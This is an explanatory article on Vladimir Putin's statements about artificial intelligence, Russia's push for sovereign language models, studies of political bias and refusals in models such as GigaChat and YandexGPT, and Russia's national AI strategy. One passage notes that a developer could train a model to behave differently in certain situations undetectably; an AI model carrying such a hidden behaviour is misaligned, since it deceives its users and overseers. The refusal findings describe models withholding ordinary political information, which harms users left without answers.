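# Vladimir Putin on artificial intelligence: world power, sovereignty and Russian strategy

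## The claim that the leader in AI will rule the world

Vladimir Putin made his best-known statement about artificial intelligence on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, in a televised lesson for schoolchildren in Yaroslavl. He told them that AI was the future of Russia and of all humankind, and that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". The English wording comes from *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world’* (2017), a report by RT, Russia's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. Putin put the claim differently in May 2019 and took part of it back in November 2026.

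Putin has returned to the subject regularly since he spoke in Yaroslavl in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. He has often done so at AI Journey, a conference that Sber has held in Moscow every year since 2019. Sber, or Sberbank, is a state-controlled bank run by German Gref. It develops the GigaChat large language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and analyse language. A foundation model is a large general model on which companies build many products; Kremlin translators often write "fundamental model". An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, with little or no human direction at each step. At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin said that foundation models, which a couple of years earlier had only answered users' requests, were becoming the "brain" of such agents, according to *ИИ вышел на качественно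 иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин* (2026), a report by the state news agency РИА Новости (RIA Novosti).

### The lesson in Yaroslavl

The lesson coincided with a careers forum for school pupils. Representatives of the space agency Roscosmos, the nuclear company Rosatom and the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre, were due to advise them, according to RIA News' *President of Russia* (2017). RT put the total audience at more than a million, with pupils and teachers from 16,000 schools.

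Putin opened by talking about competition. Some countries have far larger populations than Russia, he said, and some have better technology and administration, so Russia would need "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. During the 45 minutes he also talked about space, medicine, the human brain and machines that people can operate with their eyes.

In brief remarks on AI, Putin said that it brought "colossal opportunities" and threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it would rule the world. He said it would be "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position", in the translation of AP's *Putin* (2017), and that if Russia came to lead, it would share its know-how with everyone, as it already shared its nuclear technology. He also forecast that drones would fight the wars of the future. AAP's *Putin* (2017) quoted him as saying that a side whose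 drones were destroyed by the enemy's "will have no other choice but to surrender".

Kremlin.ru's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), in the English version reposted by the newsletter Johnson's Russia List, contains Putin's opening remarks but nothing on AI. The wording quoted in English therefore comes from news reports. Neither RT nor CNN reported what prompted the remark, so it is unclear from their accounts whether it was an offhand reply to a pupil or part of a prepared speech. The difference matters a little because an offhand reply deserves less weight.

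Translations of the sentence differ only slightly. AP has "the one who becomes the leader" where RT has "whoever", and CNN's version, carried by GantNews, matches RT's. In CNN's translation, Putin also hoped that no particular "pair of hands" would get a monopoly. The Russian word translated as "ruler" is probably *vlastelin*, which could equally be translated as "master" or "overlord". Russian journalists used that word when Putin recalled the remark in 2026, for instance in the headline of a report by the business news outlet RBC, *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026).

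The main differences are in what journalists added around the quotation. AP opened its report by saying that whoever "reaches a breakthrough" would dominate the world, which is much more specific than leading. CNN wrote of "the country that takes the lead", but the quotation doesn't mention a country, and AIwire's *Putin* (2017) noted at the time that the leader might be a company or a region such as the European Union. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* added that the winner would also lead in "military might", a phrase that appears in none of the translations.

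### The version of May 2019

On 30 May 2019 Putin repeated the claim at a meeting on AI at School 21, a Moscow school that the state and Sberbank had set up to train programmers. This time the condition was a monopoly rather than leadership. "If someone can have a monopoly in the field of artificial intelligence", he said, then "they will rule the world", as translated in *Putin notes importance of developing AI technology for quick decisions*, a report by the state news agency TASS.

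A leader in AI may be only a few months ahead of rivals with nearly the same technology, whereas a monopolist has no rivals. Putin's 2019 version, about monopoly, is much easier to defend but also much less informative. Most people would agree that sole possession of a technology useful for nearly everything would bring extraordinary power, but would question whether anybody could get it. Putin may not have intended a change. In Yaroslavl he went straight from the leader to the monopolist, as if the two were the same, and RBC's journalists in 2026 summarised his old position as a claim about monopoly.

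In 2019 Putin added a reason for his claim, saying that AI allows fast, real-time decisions "based on the analysis of huge amounts of information", which gives its users "tremendous advantages in quality and effectiveness". He said its effect on the economy, labour productivity, management, education and health care was unprecedented. Countries were already competing for the lead, he said, and the pace of new products was growing exponentially. He wanted Russia to have "universal solutions" that would work in any industry, as well as algorithms for narrow tasks. He concluded that Russia needed "technological sovereignty" in AI, an early form of his later call for Russian models. His government was by then preparing a national strategy.

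### What the argument needs

Neither speech sets out an argument in full. To get from "this country leads in AI" to "this country rules the world", something like the following has to hold:

1. AI lets its owner make faster and better decisions.
2. Those decisions turn into economic and military power.
3. The leader can keep its lead, and does not lose it through copying, trade or the departure of its engineers.
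4. Rivals cannot catch up, however much they spend.

Putin defends the claim about decisions in his 2019 speech, which is mostly about it. The claim is plausible, though he gave no figures. He also gives some support for the step from decisions to power. For economic power, he lists the areas that AI will change. For military power, the closest he comes to an argument is his forecast about drones, that if machines do the fighting, the side with better machines will win.

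That forecast supports the claim less than it appears to. TWZ's *Putin Says Whoever Has the Best Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017), an article on a military news site, cautions that Putin was not speaking specifically about military uses of AI. Human pilots can also fly drones remotely, so drone warfare favors the leader in AI only if autonomy decides which fleet wins. It is also doubtful that an army without drones must surrender. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones, and the war has not ended in such a surrender.

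Putin offers almost no support for the idea that a lead in AI lasts. His remark about exponential speed comes closest. If new products arrive ever faster, the leader may pull away, but whatever it has today also goes out of date sooner.

Putin assumes that rivals cannot catch up, but his own comparison with nuclear technology weakens that assumption. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet test of 1949, and it did not rule the world in that time. His promise to share know-how also assumes that other countries can acquire it. The promise is less generous than it sounds, because Russia shares nuclear technology largely by building power stations abroad and supplying their fuel, which leaves customers dependent on the supplier for decades.

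Three days after the lesson, Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, raised an argument in *Fortune* that would fill the gap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, among others, worry that early AI could develop into superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, so quickly that every competing research effort falls hopelessly behind. If they are right, a small lead quickly becomes a monopoly, and Putin's two versions of the claim amount to the same thing. Meyer thought that Putin's warning was in line with this fear, and it may be. But Putin's reported remarks were about decisions, productivity and drones, and nothing in them suggests that he had such a mechanism in mind.

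### How people took the remark

Putin made the remark while technology leaders were arguing about the dangers of AI. In July 2017 Musk had told American state governors that people should be "really concerned" about AI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had called such talk "pretty irresponsible". In August Musk was one of 117 technology leaders who asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to EWDN's *Putin to Russian students*. Musk responded to Putin that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3". Political Wire's *Putin Says Whoever Leads AI Will Rule World* (2017) reported the response, citing The Verge.

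Musk's comment about the race for AI was consistent with Putin's claim about what the winner would gain. The more a government believes that the leader in AI will rule the world, the more tempted it will be to use force to stop a rival from getting there first, even if the belief is false.

Writers on security soon cited the sentence as evidence that an arms race had begun. CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* reproduces an extract from a *WIRED* article on the subject that opens with it. The *Texas National Security Review* article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* starts with the same quotation and credits Putin with moving AI to the forefront of international politics. When he repeated the claim in 2019, Defense One's *Putin Drops Hints about Upcoming National AI Strategy* took him to mean that AI would give any government with a big enough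 lead unprecedented power, including military power. TechRadar still ran the 2017 sentence as a quote of the day in July 2026.

Meyer objected early on that some "more excitable outlets" had reported that Russia would use AI to take over the world, when Putin had said that a monopoly would be undesirable and had offered to share. AP also used the verb "warned".

Meyer is right about the wording. The sentence is conditional and names no country, and Putin immediately followed it with a wish that nobody should win. But a warning can also be a call to compete. Putin had just told a million schoolchildren that Russia's sovereignty depended on outdoing its competitors, and he then named AI as the field whose leader would rule the world. He has since directed his warning about monopoly at the West, as he did at AI Journey in November 2023, GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*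 reports.

Putin's line from a school lesson is poor evidence of an arms race, because it doesn't show what armies are doing. Gregory C. Allen, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gave better evidence in comments that EWDN carried. He noted that Russia's military robots and drones ran on remote control in 2017, but that the defence ministry had announced in April of that year that the army would receive AI-powered robotic units by 2025. The announcement came months before Putin's lesson, and its significance doesn't depend on what he said there.

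### The statement of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, at a press conference in Shenzhen after a meeting with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Putin said that Russia had a global advantage in AI, according to RT на русском's *Путин заявил о глобальном преимуществе России в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Аль-Юсифи (2026) explained in *Путин*, written for the state news site Vesti, that the advantage was in energy. The claim is about the electricity that AI consumes, not the quality of Russia's models.

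A week later, Putin returned to his Yaroslavl remark at AI Journey, where President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan was his guest. He recalled saying ten years earlier (it was actually nine) that a country that achieved leadership in creating AI would be master of the world. He said the situation had changed radically since then, and that possessing even the newest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority or lasting development, according to *Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), a report by the business news agency Prime. To lead, he said, a country also had to get people and autonomous systems working together as harmoniously as possible, and to rebuild its management, production, economy and social sphere for that purpose.

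Putin said almost everyone will have to learn to work with autonomous systems, setting them difficult and original tasks without blindly handing over decisions, according to Рутковская (2026), in *Путин*. He said AI agents were already pushing out junior staff and could in time replace middle-level staff too, so employers would need people who can design complex digital systems and coordinate groups of agents.

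News outlets disagreed about whether Putin had changed his mind. RBC reported in its headline that he had revised his words. Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро* (2026) reported him as saying that the leaders in AI will be masters of the world and that he had said so ten years ago. Prime quotes the key sentences at length, and RT en Español's *Putin revela las claves para liderar el desarrollo de la IA* (2026) gives them the same meaning, so Infox.ru most likely reported his recollection of the earlier claim and missed the "however" that followed.

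Putin did revise his claim, but by less than RBC's headline suggests. He gave up the idea that having the best AI brings power by itself. The reason he gave in 2019 always had this weakness, because an office gains nothing from a fast decision it cannot act on. He did not admit to having been wrong in 2017, and on his account the world has changed since then. He also said nothing against the claim that whoever has a monopoly on AI will rule the world, since he was talking about owning the newest generation of AI, which several countries can do at once.

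In the same address he came nearer than before to explaining why latecomers might fail to catch up. According to the summary in Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), he said that the most advanced foundation models keep getting more expensive, that developers are building giant computing centres, and that overcoming these barriers takes huge new investment. He used this to question whether the spending will pay off, rather than to argue that the leaders are out of reach, and mentioned the risk to the banks that lend for it. Both that doubt and the new emphasis on putting AI to work are convenient for Russia, whose models trail the American and Chinese ones but which can still hope to win a contest over who uses AI best.

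## The argument for Russia's own AI models

Putin developed his case for Russian AI models in his yearly speeches at AI Journey. In the first four, he mostly spoke of AI as a matter of development and said Russia must not fall behind. From 2023 he described foreign models as a danger, at first because of the values they carry and later also because a foreign supplier could turn them off.

### The addresses from 2019 to 2026

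In November 2019 Putin told the conference that Russia should become one of the global leaders in AI because its place in the world depended on it. TASS reported him as saying that a country's strength, however great, could fall to zero if it refused to change. In December 2020, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype*, he said that AI was not a passing fashion and that whole countries had "slept through" a technological breakthrough and disappeared from the historical stage overnight.

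Putin's 2021 address is less well known, but the conference venue published long quotations from it (WTC Moscow, 2021). He wanted Russia to move from experiments to full projects, with tax incentives for companies that bought Russian software and computers. He also spoke against a monopoly on data inside Russia, which would hold back competition. He said that whoever makes the best use of technology for people's well-being wins the global competition. In 2026 he presented a similar idea as a consequence of changed times.

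On 24 November 2022, nine months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Putin set the goal of mass adoption of AI in every sector within the decade. He called for "technological, digital and, to a large extent, cultural, and educational sovereignty", according to TASS's *Russia needs to mass implement AI in all areas this decade*. He also said Russia should study the best foreign work but "not mindlessly duplicate" it, according to TASS's *Putin urges not to copy foreign IT solutions*.

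A year later, Putin spoke about the bias of Western models. "Monopolistic dominance of such foreign technology in Russia is unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible", he said on 24 November 2023, in AP's translation. He said that when developers give a machine a creative task and it works only from English-language data, the algorithm may indicate that Russian culture, science, music and literature "simply do not exist". He called this the "cancellation" of Russia and said that an AI built to Western standards could be xenophobic. According to Meduza's retelling of the speech, *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023), he added that the same could happen to other cultures. He proposed building Russian models on "traditional values" and asked libraries and archives to give developers data free of charge, according to TASS's *West’s monopoly on AI 'dangerous'*.

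In December 2024 Putin said Russia needs its own research to keep its "worldview sovereignty", by which he means a country's control over the values and ideas that its technology passes on. He said that humans still lay down the principles of AI, and that their own values, language, history and national interests guide them. The transcript in the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024) shows that he wanted Russia to create such technologies itself, though not in isolation, by working with "those who are willing to work".

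Putin was stricter in his 2025 speech, saying that language models can shape the "semantic space of entire countries" and that "we cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems". He also came closest to defining a sovereign model when he said that Russian specialists must train and fully supervise the whole range of such models at all stages, including the testing of the final product, TASS reports in *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*. He would allow only Russian models in national security and intelligence work, so that data does not leave the country, Bryanski (2025) reports for Reuters in *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*.

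On 26 November 2026 Putin said that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly suggests these very values to millions of people and shapes their consciousness", and that Russia must not end up in a situation where someone outside presses a button "and everything stops working" (Kommersant, *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России*, 2026). He described this as a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking" (Kommersant, *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях*, 2026). RT на русском reported that he also said Russians had to set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of their own foundation models.

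Putin tends to combine these two claims, one about influence and one about supply, but they need different evidence, and a country could solve one problem without solving the other.

### Do models pass on foreign values?

The claim about influence supports the case for Russian models only if models carry values, users absorb those values, and a model made in Russia carries different values from a foreign one.

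The evidence for the first claim is good. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) tested it on the war in Ukraine, the subject where Russia and the West disagree most. He asked three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war, ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian. He repeated each question ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 responses. His measure is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it runs from -100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

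The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, with a balance of -70.49 in Ukrainian and -44.97 in Russian. A Russian who asks an American chatbot about the war will therefore usually get an answer that the Kremlin dislikes, and Putin is right to that extent. But the Russian answers were about 25 points closer to the Russian position than the Ukrainian answers were, even though no Russian company was involved. This is hard to reconcile with his description of a machine that draws only on English text.

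*Clash of Languages* (2026) similarly found that the language of the prompt accounted for five times as much of the structured variation in political answers as the choice of model. If that holds generally, replacing an American model with a Russian one would change the answers less than Putin expects, because Russians already write their prompts in Russian.

Chupilkin suggests that the differences come from the training text in each language, including wartime propaganda. He did not trace any narrative through the training data, but he cites other researchers' evidence that further training on Chinese state media can shift a model's answers. If he is right, Russia could influence foreign models too. The archives that Putin wants institutions to digitise would end up in American and Chinese models if Russia put them on the open internet.

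Putin's complaint has some support on culture in general, as opposed to the war. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models an international survey used to compare national cultures. When the prompt named no culture, most models gave answers closest to those of the United States. Telling the models to answer as someone from another country moved seven of the eight closer to that country, though they had trouble with Japan and China. The six countries in the study did not include Russia. Still, these findings fall well short of showing "cancellation", because a model with an American outlook can also know a great deal about Tolstoy.

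There is less evidence that users absorb the views that models express. Chupilkin did not test this. He cites experiments in which GPT-4 persuaded people in structured online debates, but leaves open whether chatbots change anyone's beliefs about the war. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, found that a model's persuasiveness does not depend on which country people think it comes from. This slightly supports Putin's case, since it suggests that Russians would not discount an argument merely because they believed the model was American. But shaping the consciousness of millions of people is a much larger effect than winning an argument, and Putin has offered no evidence for it.

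The third assumption, that a model made in Russia would carry Russian values, is the weakest. China has had far more money and talent than Russia to devote to the problem, yet *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that American values persist in Chinese models. The study compared models' answers with those of Chinese and American participants on two questionnaires. On the World Values Survey, models resembled people from their own country somewhat more, but on a questionnaire about moral foundations the result depended on the analysis. In one analysis, Chinese origin did not reduce the skew towards American answers.

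*Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared Google's open model Gemma 3 with three versions that other developers had trained further: Saiga for Russian, and Lapa and MamayLM for Ukrainian. The study tested all four on ten disputed wartime narratives, such as the denial of the killings at Bucha, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. Surprisingly, the Russian-oriented model rejected Russian disinformation most strongly, and a Ukrainian-oriented one resisted it least when the question was in Russian.

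Neither Sber nor Yandex made Saiga, and a model built on Gemma may still give answers that reflect Gemma's views. A model that a Russian company trains from scratch on Russian text could behave differently. But the result shows that adapting a model to a language does not guarantee that its answers will match the politics of that language's speakers, let alone those of their government.

### What GigaChat and YandexGPT leave out

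*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including the two best-known Russian ones. The researchers asked each model to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures from around the world, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported. They kept 156,486 responses and counted how often each model refused to answer.

Refusals were rare overall, at 3.3%, but GigaChat and YandexGPT had very high refusal rates in Russian, and both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Many of their refusals repeated the same text for quite different questions, which Noels and colleagues take as a sign that a filter outside the model replaces the answer with a prepared message. In one case, YandexGPT answered a question about Hunter Biden by saying that the internet had many sites on the subject and linking to a search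 page.

The figures describe old versions, GigaChat Max in preview and YandexGPT 4 Lite, and the companies may have changed their filters since. Some refusals may only mean that the model lacked information about the person. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters, also refused often, most of all about people from the United States and other developed countries. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often about people from China than about others.

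The finding is still awkward for Putin, who accused Western models of behaving as if Russia did not exist. In this test, Russian models were the most inclined to say nothing about Russian politicians when used in Russian.

A different test found nothing especially Russian about GigaChat. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had models choose between two countries' views of the same disputed event. On events involving Britain and China, GigaChat-Max rated both views as equal in 52.6% of cases, close to Alibaba's Qwen (63.2%) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (68.4%), while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini never did. The percentages imply only about 19 events, and Russia had no stake in them, so I doubt the result shows much about how GigaChat handles Russia's own disputes.

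### Can a foreign supplier switch Russia off?

Putin's evidence for the claim about supply comes from outside AI. He said in 2026 that "our partners simply left" and put Russian enterprises in a difficult position, referring to the foreign companies that pulled out after the invasion of Ukraine. He gave no example of a supplier cutting off an AI model that Russians depended on.

Putin could have made a stronger case by pointing to restrictions on Russian access to American software. OpenAI left Russia off its list of supported countries when it launched ChatGPT, and Anthropic and Google did the same with Claude and Gemini. Russians have used these models through virtual private networks and resellers, but in July 2024 OpenAI began blocking software connections from countries it does not support. In June 2024 the US Treasury also banned Americans from supplying Russia with cloud services for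 business management and engineering software, starting that September. The ban did not cover chatbots as such, but it shows that a government can order suppliers to cut off software that companies use every day.

The danger of losing access to foreign models is real, and Russia is already normally denied the leading American ones. Its official dependence on those models is therefore small, because a bank or ministry cannot build much on a service it is not allowed to buy.

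But the claim about supply doesn't show that Russia has to train its own models. A supplier can switch off a model only if it runs on someone else's computers. Alibaba, DeepSeek and others publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model indefinitely. If Alibaba stopped publishing the weights of its Qwen models, a Russian company with a copy on its own servers would lose access to later versions but keep the one it has.

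Putin also warned that outsiders might start using a program "covertly and in their own interests", a danger that downloading a model does not remove. A developer could in principle train a model to behave differently in certain situations, and nobody can yet reliably find such behaviour by inspecting the weights. That is a good reason to want control over training for military or intelligence work, but a weak one for a shop's customer service.

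### How Russian the Russian models are

By Putin's definition of 2025, with Russian specialists in charge of training at all stages, several prominent Russian models do not qualify as sovereign.

In his 2024 address, Putin praised the work of Sber, Yandex, T-Bank, MTS and VK as achievements of Russian companies. T-Bank's T-Pro and T-Lite, released that December, are further-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and T-Pro 2.0, from 2025, builds on Qwen 3. T-Bank says so in its descriptions of the models and has defended the method as far cheaper than training a model from scratch.

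Yandex trained the small YandexGPT 5 Lite from scratch, but started the larger YandexGPT 5 Pro, released in February 2025, from the weights of a Qwen 2.5 model. Yandex disclosed this itself and said it had then trained the model further.

Sber has the best claim to meeting Putin's definition, which concerns who trains and tests a model. It says it trained GigaChat from scratch, including GigaChat 3 Ultra, a model with 702 billion parameters whose weights it published in November 2025. The design follows that of DeepSeek's V3, which lets developers run the model with existing software. A model with a borrowed design can still meet the definition, which also doesn't cover dependence on imported chips.

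Building on Qwen is a sensible choice for a company with limited computing power, and it addresses most of the worry that a foreign supplier could switch off access. It does nothing for worldview sovereignty. If American values persist in Chinese models, a Russian model built on one may carry them too.

### Protection or control

Putin presents the policy as protection. A few American and Chinese companies make most of the models the world uses, and people in smaller cultures have reason to worry about that, whatever they think of the Russian government. Noels and colleagues, who documented the refusals of the Russian models, themselves recommend investing in "indigenous AI systems" and a wider range of regional models. According to a headline in Vedomosti, Putin has also proposed a smartphone window that would let users decide which AI app to use.

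Critics see the policy as an extension of the state's control over information. AP placed the 2023 speech in the context of Putin's long crackdown on the opposition and civil society, which has included the promotion of "traditional values". In *Russia Bets on "Sovereign AI" to Guard Culture From Western Digital Influence*, an article for a Ukrainian outlet, Kohanets cites the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, which sees the policy as both a national security measure and a way to promote a Russian worldview.

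The case for building AI on Russian values depends largely on who defines those values. Putin approved an official list of traditional values by decree in November 2022, a year before he asked developers to build on them. Russians disagree about politics, religion and the war, and a model that followed the decree would leave out those disagreements, even though they are part of the country's actual culture.

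The two readings also lead to different expectations about how Russian models should handle Russian politics. If the aim were only to protect Russians from a foreign slant, GigaChat and YandexGPT ought to be better than American models at answering questions about Russian politicians, but in the 2025 test they were more likely to refuse. The refusals leave users without answers whatever the reason, but they don't prove that the Kremlin ordered them. Since March 2022 Russians have risked prison for spreading what the state considers false information about the army, and a company could decide for itself that refusing is safer.

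Putin wants to promote Russia's values as well as protect them. In 2026 he said that Russia should keep its identity and also prove "the advantage of our value orientations", and he has offered to help other countries build models in their own languages. If models instil their makers' values without users noticing, those countries have as much reason to be wary of GigaChat as Russia has to be wary of ChatGPT.

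## The national strategy and what it has produced

Putin's statements on AI become policy through a fairly regular process. He signs a decree that sets goals, the government writes a federal project and funds it from the budget, and companies, mainly Sber and Yandex, build the systems. The most important decree, No. 490 of 10 October 2019, approved the National AI Strategy, which Putin revised in February 2024 and proposed revising again in November 2026. Several of the first goals were due in 2024, and Russia missed the most concrete one, which was to have processors as good as any in the world.

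### The decree of October 2019

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the full text into English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy's stated aims are a better life for Russians, national security and the rule of law, and a competitive economy with "leading positions the world over" in AI. Putin ordered the government to write a federal project called "Artificial Intelligence" by mid-December 2019, to set aside money in every budget from 2020 to 2030, and to report to him on progress each year.

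Most of the goals have no numerical targets. Putin left the government to set indicators and target values later. By 2024 Russia was to have significantly more AI specialists, more widely cited research, open-source software libraries used worldwide, and datasets on public platforms. By 2030 its software companies and universities were to be among the world's leaders, and the shortage of specialists was to be over. The priorities for basic research include algorithms that imitate a bee swarm or an ant hill.

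The goals for chips were much more specific. By 2024 Russian microprocessors were to be "not inferior to their global equivalents" in speed and energy efficiency. By 2030 they were to be on sale at home and abroad, and specialised data centres were to run on them.

The budget was small for such aims. At a meeting on 30 May 2019, Putin said that a monopolist in AI would rule the world and called on Russia to "multiply funding for AI research". Deputy prime minister Maksim Akimov told him the federal project might cost about 90 billion roubles ($1.3 billion) over six years, according to TASS's *AI research requires additional funding, says Putin* (2019). Akimov wanted to spend it on research into algorithms, prototypes at leading companies and subsidies for trial projects that businesses might find too risky. By comparison, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI alone less than two months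 later.

The government then approved much less. Its federal project, adopted eight months late in August 2020, provided roughly 30 billion roubles for 2021 to 2024, part of it from companies. This excludes military spending and what Sber and Yandex spend on their own models, which are probably much larger. Still, a government that believed AI decides who rules the world would have budgeted more.

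### The targets of 2024

Under the decree, Putin was supposed to amend the strategy every three years, which made a new version due in October 2022. He announced one in November 2023. Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reported that it would be "much more ambitious". In Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly*, he said the main change was more research on generative AI and large language models. He also said that Russian supercomputer capacity had to grow at least tenfold, and that students and even schoolchildren working on AI should get special terms for using the supercomputers.

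Putin signed the revision, Decree No. 124, on 15 February 2024. It finally gave the strategy numbers:

| Measure | 2022 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined power of supercomputers | 0.073 exaflops | at least 1 exaflop |
| University graduates in AI, per year | 3,048 | at least 15,500 |
| Workers with skills in using AI | 5% | at least 80% |
| Citizens who trust AI | 55% | at least 80% |
| Organisations' yearly spending on AI | 123 billion roubles | at least 850 billion roubles |

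Some of these targets could be met without achieving much. Nearly anyone who has used a chatbot at work could count as a worker with AI skills. Trust is an odd target, since people can have good reasons not to trust a system, and the level of trust a poll finds depends heavily on the question. In one poll Vesti linked to, fewer than 10% of Russians were ready to trust AI with important financial decisions.

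The target for computing power is the most informative. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The 2022 baseline of 0.073 exaflops is almost exactly the combined speed of the seven Russian machines then on the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers. On the test used for that ranking, one American machine, Frontier in Tennessee, passed one exaflop in May 2022. Putin's 2030 target for all of Russia is therefore slightly below what a single American laboratory had eight years earlier.

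The TOP500 test is an imperfect measure of computing power for AI, because it requires more precise arithmetic than training a model does and many companies don't enter their machines. But counting chips doesn't improve the comparison for Russia. Reaching one exaflop on that test takes roughly 15,000 to 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 of them at one site in Memphis in 2024.

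### A headquarters, a committee and a plan

The 2019 strategy gave a government commission on digital development the job of coordinating the work, helped by an association of companies. By November 2025 Putin thought this was not enough. In his AI Journey address he told the government and his administration to create a headquarters to lead the AI industry, and called for a national plan to introduce AI across the country. According to *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry* (2025), a note by the law firm KKMP, the government already had an analytical centre for this purpose, but it was formally under the digital ministry and had too little administrative power. Bryanski described the new body as a task force to coordinate work on Russian generative models.

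Putin returned to both ideas on 10 April 2026, when he met officials and the heads of Russian IT companies at the Kremlin. They mainly discussed speeding up AI adoption and building a lasting technological base in Russia, according to Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* (2026). GMT8 Press' *Putin announced the establishment of a committee* (2026) reports that he announced a committee to develop the AI strategy and coordinate the work. This is probably the previous November's headquarters under another name.

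At the same meeting Putin instructed the government to write the national plan, with the goal of using AI in every sector by 2030, nearly the same goal he had set in 2022. He also asked for advances in defence and security and more effort to promote Russian systems abroad, according to *Putin orders major AI project* (2026), an RT article. None of the five targets in the table concerns the armed forces, so they can't be used to judge military progress.

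The plan took the rest of the year. In September a government subcommission considered indicators for 2027 to 2030, each with target values and a responsible official. The staff of Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister in charge, told the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the indicators would measure what AI achieves in particular industries and regions, not just the number of pilot projects. The change is sensible, but it suggests that the government had not measured those results adequately in the previous seven years.

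On 8 October Grigorenko told Vesti that the plan contained about 170 measures and that he expected the government to adopt it within a month. He said it had to pass in 2026 because ministries were already drawing up budgets around it. On 24 November Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said that a draft was ready, and two days later Putin, who had first asked for a plan a year earlier, proposed approving it.

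### The proposals of November 2026

At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin also proposed updating the strategy. Balakirev (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*, quotes him as saying it runs to 2036. This is puzzling because the 2019 and 2024 versions both run to 2030. Dmitry Chernyshenko, another deputy prime minister, also gave 2030 as the end date at an AI Journey session that the Moscow university HSE reported on.

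Putin most likely meant the new version. In May 2024 he signed a decree on Russia's national development goals that covers the period to 2036, and the government has since been aligning other plans with that date. If he did mean the new version, the six extra years would make it easy to postpone the 2030 targets, and the new text will show whether Putin keeps them.

He made four proposals for supporting Russian models, according to Luan (2026), in *普京：俄需更新2036年前人工智能国家战略*, a report for the Chinese state agency Xinhua:

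- Institutions should digitise large amounts of reliable data for training.
- Every operating system on mobile devices in Russia should have a page where users choose an AI model or agent, with Russian products among the options.
- The state should create conditions for faster adoption, so that investing in Russian models pays off.
- Scientists and the national technology projects should use AI more, to turn research into products sooner.

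The choice page is the cheapest of these and may be the most effective. After Google settled a case with the Russian competition authority in 2017 by offering Android users a choice of search engine, Yandex's share of searches on Android phones rose considerably. A choice page can win users for a product that is nearly as good as its rivals, but it doesn't improve the product, and Russians who want a foreign model for difficult work will presumably still choose one.

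Putin's other proposals covered data centres, stronger power grids, cooling and energy saving. He wanted public-private partnerships that would let companies build data centres quickly and connect them directly to working power stations, RIA Novosti reports. Two days earlier he had ordered a programme for building data centres in the regions. He had also stressed electricity in his November 2025 address, saying that growing nuclear capacity would allow Russia to keep expanding its computing power for AI, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*.

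Russia has plenty of energy, while data centres in the United States can wait years for a grid connection. But chips and servers make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and electricity is of little use without them. The partnership also needs investors who are willing to pay, and Putin himself has doubts about the returns.

### Chips and computing power

Mishustin said on 24 November that Russia had the whole technological chain it needed to create world-class models, according to Vesti. But Russia makes no advanced chips, and its supercomputers for training AI date from before the full-scale invasion and use older Nvidia processors, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Two days after Mishustin spoke, Putin named a shortage of complex components, along with electricity and grids, as a bottleneck in the technological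 race.

The 2019 goal for processors depended on foreign factories. The Russian designers Baikal Electronics and MCST had their most advanced chips made in Taiwan by TSMC, which stopped supplying them after the invasion. Even those chips were general-purpose processors that could not replace Nvidia's. Russian factories can make chips only with technology that the leading manufacturers introduced about twenty years ago.

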